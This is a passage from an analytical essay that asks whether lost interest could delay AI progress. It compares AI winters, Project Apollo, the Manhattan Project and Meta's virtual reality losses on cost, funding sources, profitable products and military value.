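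The true delay was probably shorter, because AlexNet needed data as well as computing power. It learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs in ImageNet, a collection researchers released in 2009. If nobody could have assembled such a collection much earlier, the delay was closer to three years. But more interest in neural networks might have led someone to start collecting photographs sooner.

Both winters ended, which fits Loosemore and Goertzel's argument that a "permanent winter" is too unstable to last. But during those winters, businesses, scientists and video game players kept paying for faster chips that AI could later use, regardless of interest in AI. Today AI is the main reason companies invest in the most advanced chips, so a loss of interest in AI would also slow progress in computing. The earlier winters may therefore understate how much delay a new one would cause.

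### The Moon after Apollo

Project Apollo landed twelve people on the Moon between July 1969 and December 1972. It cost $19.4 billion, or about $98 billion in 2008 dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. A single government funded the program and began cutting that funding before the first landing. The table uses figures from The Planetary Society's *Historical NASA Budget Dataset*.

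| Fiscal year | Stage | NASA's share of US government spending | NASA's budget in 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | President Kennedy proposes a Moon landing | 0.76% | $14.9 billion |
| 1964 | Largest budget after inflation | 3.52% | $70.1 billion |
| 1966 | Largest share of spending | 4.41% | $64.9 billion |
| 1969 | Last budget before the first landing | 2.31% | $42.9 billion |
| 1973 | Last landing | 1.35% | $28.8 billion |
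| 1975 | After Apollo | 0.98% | $23.0 billion |
| 2001 | First long-term crew on the International Space Station (November 2000) | 0.76% | $26.7 billion |
| 2026 | First crewed flight around the Moon since Apollo | 0.33% | $24.4 billion |

By 1969 NASA's budget was nearly 40% below its 1964 peak. The cuts didn't prevent the first Moon landing, because NASA had already paid for most of the development, but they left little money for what came after. In 1970 NASA cancelled its last three planned landings.

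Polls show that many Americans doubted Apollo was worth its cost even at its height, not only after interest faded. In *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight*, Launius (2003) found only one poll in which most Americans thought it was worth the cost, and that poll, from the time of the first landing, put the figure at just 53%. In the summer of 1965, when spending was near its peak, a third of Americans wanted to cut the space budget and 16% wanted to increase it.

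Apollo went ahead because Kennedy wanted to beat the Soviet Union. In a recorded meeting in 1962, he told the head of NASA, "I am not that interested in space", and said that only the race justified the expense. After the United States won in 1969, it had no rival left to beat. The Soviet Union's Moon rocket failed on all four test flights, and the Soviets later abandoned the project.

Public opinion of human spaceflight is more favourable now than during Apollo, although NASA receives a much smaller share of the federal budget. Edwards-Levy reports in *Would you go to the moon?* that Americans in an April 2026 Ipsos poll said by 62% to 34% that sending people into space was worth the cost. The question differs from those asked about Apollo, but the contrast suggests the government's motives mattered more to NASA's funding than the public's enthusiasm. Weak public support may still have made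 the cuts easier, since few voters would punish a politician for them.

People kept flying in space after Apollo, but only in orbits close to Earth. NASA flew 135 space shuttle missions between 1981 and 2011, and crews have lived on the International Space Station since 2000. Robotic spacecraft went much farther. Nobody travelled to the Moon again until April 2026, when four astronauts flew around it on Artemis II, more than 53 years after the last Apollo mission.

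NASA still aims to land astronauts on the moon in 2028, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing*. It first has to test a lander in Earth orbit, and that test has no firm launch date (Wall, 2026, *NASA lays out plan for Artemis 3 moon-lander test flight*). If NASA meets its target, the gap between crewed moon landings will be about 55 years.

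Lost interest doesn't explain all of this gap. NASA has spent about $1.4 trillion in 2025 dollars since 1973, several times the cost of Apollo, but it chose to spend it on the shuttle, the space station and scientific missions. Robots could also do much of the science more cheaply and without risking lives. Even after the government decided to return to the Moon, the work was slow, and Artemis had cost about $93 billion by 2025.

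Still, NASA had the rockets and the experience to keep flying in 1973, so most of the delay came from a lack of will. Competition from a new rival, China, has helped to restore that will. China plans to land astronauts on the moon before 2030 (Fan and Li, 2026, *China aims for manned moon landing before 2030*). CNN's *This year could mark a space-race tipping point* (2026) describes an urgent response in Congress to China's plan for a permanent lunar settlement by 2040.

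### The Manhattan Project

The atomic bomb is the clearest example of a technology that needed no public interest. In 1939 Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard wrote to President Roosevelt about the military uses of uranium. Roosevelt gave final approval to build a bomb in December 1942, and scientists tested one in July 1945.

The Manhattan Project cost about $2.2 billion, or $22 billion in 2008 dollars. Even most of those who authorised the spending knew little about the project. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Secretary of War discouraged members of Congress from asking questions. In early 1944, congressional leaders gave the project effectively unlimited funding.

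The Manhattan Project's early money came from funds that Roosevelt could spend at his discretion, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*. Secrecy hid the rising cost, which reached five times the $400 million that Roosevelt's science adviser had estimated. At its peak the project employed nearly one in every thousand Americans, and most of these workers didn't know its purpose.

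Lack of interest among officials, rather than the public, caused some delay to the atomic bomb. Einstein's letter led only to a small committee, which achieved little for several years. The work expanded after British scientists produced encouraging calculations. Had officials acted on the letter at once, they might have saved a year or two, although physicists also needed time to learn whether a bomb was feasible. The programme slowed again after the war and did not recover until the late 1940s.

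The Manhattan Project supports the view that one determined developer is enough, but that developer was a government at war. Most Americans knew nothing about the bomb, but they supported the war effort and paid taxes for it. The fear of a German bomb that drove the project was also partly mistaken, because Germany never committed the resources needed to build one. Fear of a rival can therefore keep a project going even if the rival is barely competing.

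### Meta's virtual reality

Meta entered virtual reality in 2014 by buying the headset maker Oculus. Its Reality Labs division, which also makes smart glasses, has run losses that few other companies could afford. AllMind AI's *Meta's Reality Labs posts $4.4 billion loss in third quarter* puts them at more than $70 billion between late 2020 and autumn 2025.

Sales at Meta's Reality Labs division have remained small. In the third quarter of 2025 it lost $4.4 billion on sales of $470 million, according to Newsio's *Meta's Reality Labs posts $4.4 billion loss in third quarter* (2025). 杨 (2026) reports in *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* that a year later it lost $4.1 billion on sales of $443 million, which means it was still spending more than ten dollars for every dollar of sales.

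Meta covers Reality Labs' losses with its advertising profits. Its apps made an operating profit of $17.1 billion in the same quarter, and Reality Labs used up about 25% of it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, controls most of the shareholder votes, so other investors can't easily stop the spending.

Meta expects Reality Labs to lose another $18 billion to $19 billion in 2026. That would bring its total losses to at least $88 billion, more than twice the inflation-adjusted cost of the Manhattan Project. The money has produced better headsets and popular smart glasses, but not a mass market for virtual reality. Weak sales don't show whether indifference to virtual reality or dislike of wearing today's headsets matters more.

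How much weak demand has delayed virtual reality is hard to judge because the field has no milestone comparable to the Moon landing. But Meta's spending shows how a committed company behaves when it has few customers. The annual loss at its Reality Labs division rose from about $10 billion in 2021 to about $19 billion in 2025, or roughly 17% a year, and Meta expects it to fall to about $15 billion in 2027. An AI developer with the same commitment could keep a large laboratory open for years, but 17% growth is far below the fourfold annual growth in Anthropic's spending on computing power.

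Virtual reality also depends on users, since a virtual meeting place is useless if nobody comes. Self-improving AI may not depend on them in the same way, because a developer can benefit from an AI researcher without releasing it to customers.

### What makes a technology vulnerable

The four cases differ in cost, who could pay, whether the technology earned money before reaching its goal, and military value.

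| Technology | Cost | Independent payers | Profitable products along the way | Military value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in the 1970s and 1980s | Low; about $3 million a year for a large project | Several governments and some companies | Few | Hoped for |
| Crewed Moon flight | 0.4% of US economic output at its peak | One government after the Soviet Union gave up | Almost none | Mostly prestige |
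| Atomic bomb | 0.4% of US economic output at its peak | One government, with some allied help | None | Very high |
| Virtual reality | $18–19 billion a year at Meta | One dominant company and a few smaller investors | Few | Low |
| AI in 2026 | Hundreds of billions of dollars a year | Several large companies and at least two rival states | Many | High |

Cost is AI's greatest vulnerability if interest falls. In the 1990s a professor with a few students could keep neural network research going, but no university could pay for a frontier model today. At their peaks, Apollo and the Manhattan Project each took a share of the economy that would now equal roughly $125 billion a year. The four largest technology investors plan to spend about six times as much in 2026, though not all of it on AI.

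AI has more independent sources of funding than the Moon programme had. If one company gives up, others can continue, and China would probably continue if American companies stopped. But the companies rely on many of the same customers and lenders, so they could all lose funding at once. Two governments that fear each other are more likely to keep funding AI if interest falls than several companies that sell to the same market.

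Profitable products protect AI from falling interest more than they protected any of the earlier technologies. Apollo earned almost nothing before or after it reached the Moon, whereas sales of each new AI model can help fund the next. This protection depends on customers still valuing improvements. If they decided last year's model was good enough, developers could have healthy sales and still struggle to justify a much larger investment.

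Technologies that need wide adoption are also more vulnerable to falling interest than those a government buys for itself. Live Science's *Can Energy Innovation Learn From the Manhattan and Apollo Projects?* quotes researchers who point out that both projects served "a single, government 'customer'". Companies and households, however, have to buy the results of energy research. The US government spent about $118 billion on this research over 35 years, more than it spent on Apollo, but most programmes shrank during the 1980s as oil prices fell.

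AI belongs partly to each group. It is a product that needs customers, but it is also a research tool that serves the AI developer that built it, much as the bomb served the government that paid for it. Unlike a government, though, a developer can't raise taxes, so it still needs money from others.

Governments are less likely to let AI research stop because it has military value. They already treat the most capable models as strategic, as the US export controls on Anthropic's models showed in June 2026. But military value doesn't guarantee enough money to maintain the present pace. The Manhattan Project aimed to build a specific weapon, and officials who see no equally clear use for superintelligence might pay only for narrower military systems.

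These comparisons can't show how often lost interest delays a technology. The cases are famous and differ sharply from one another, and a different set, such as the undeveloped technologies Grace lists, would give a different result. Even if these four were a random sample and two of them were seriously delayed, the true proportion of technologies seriously delayed could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 93%.
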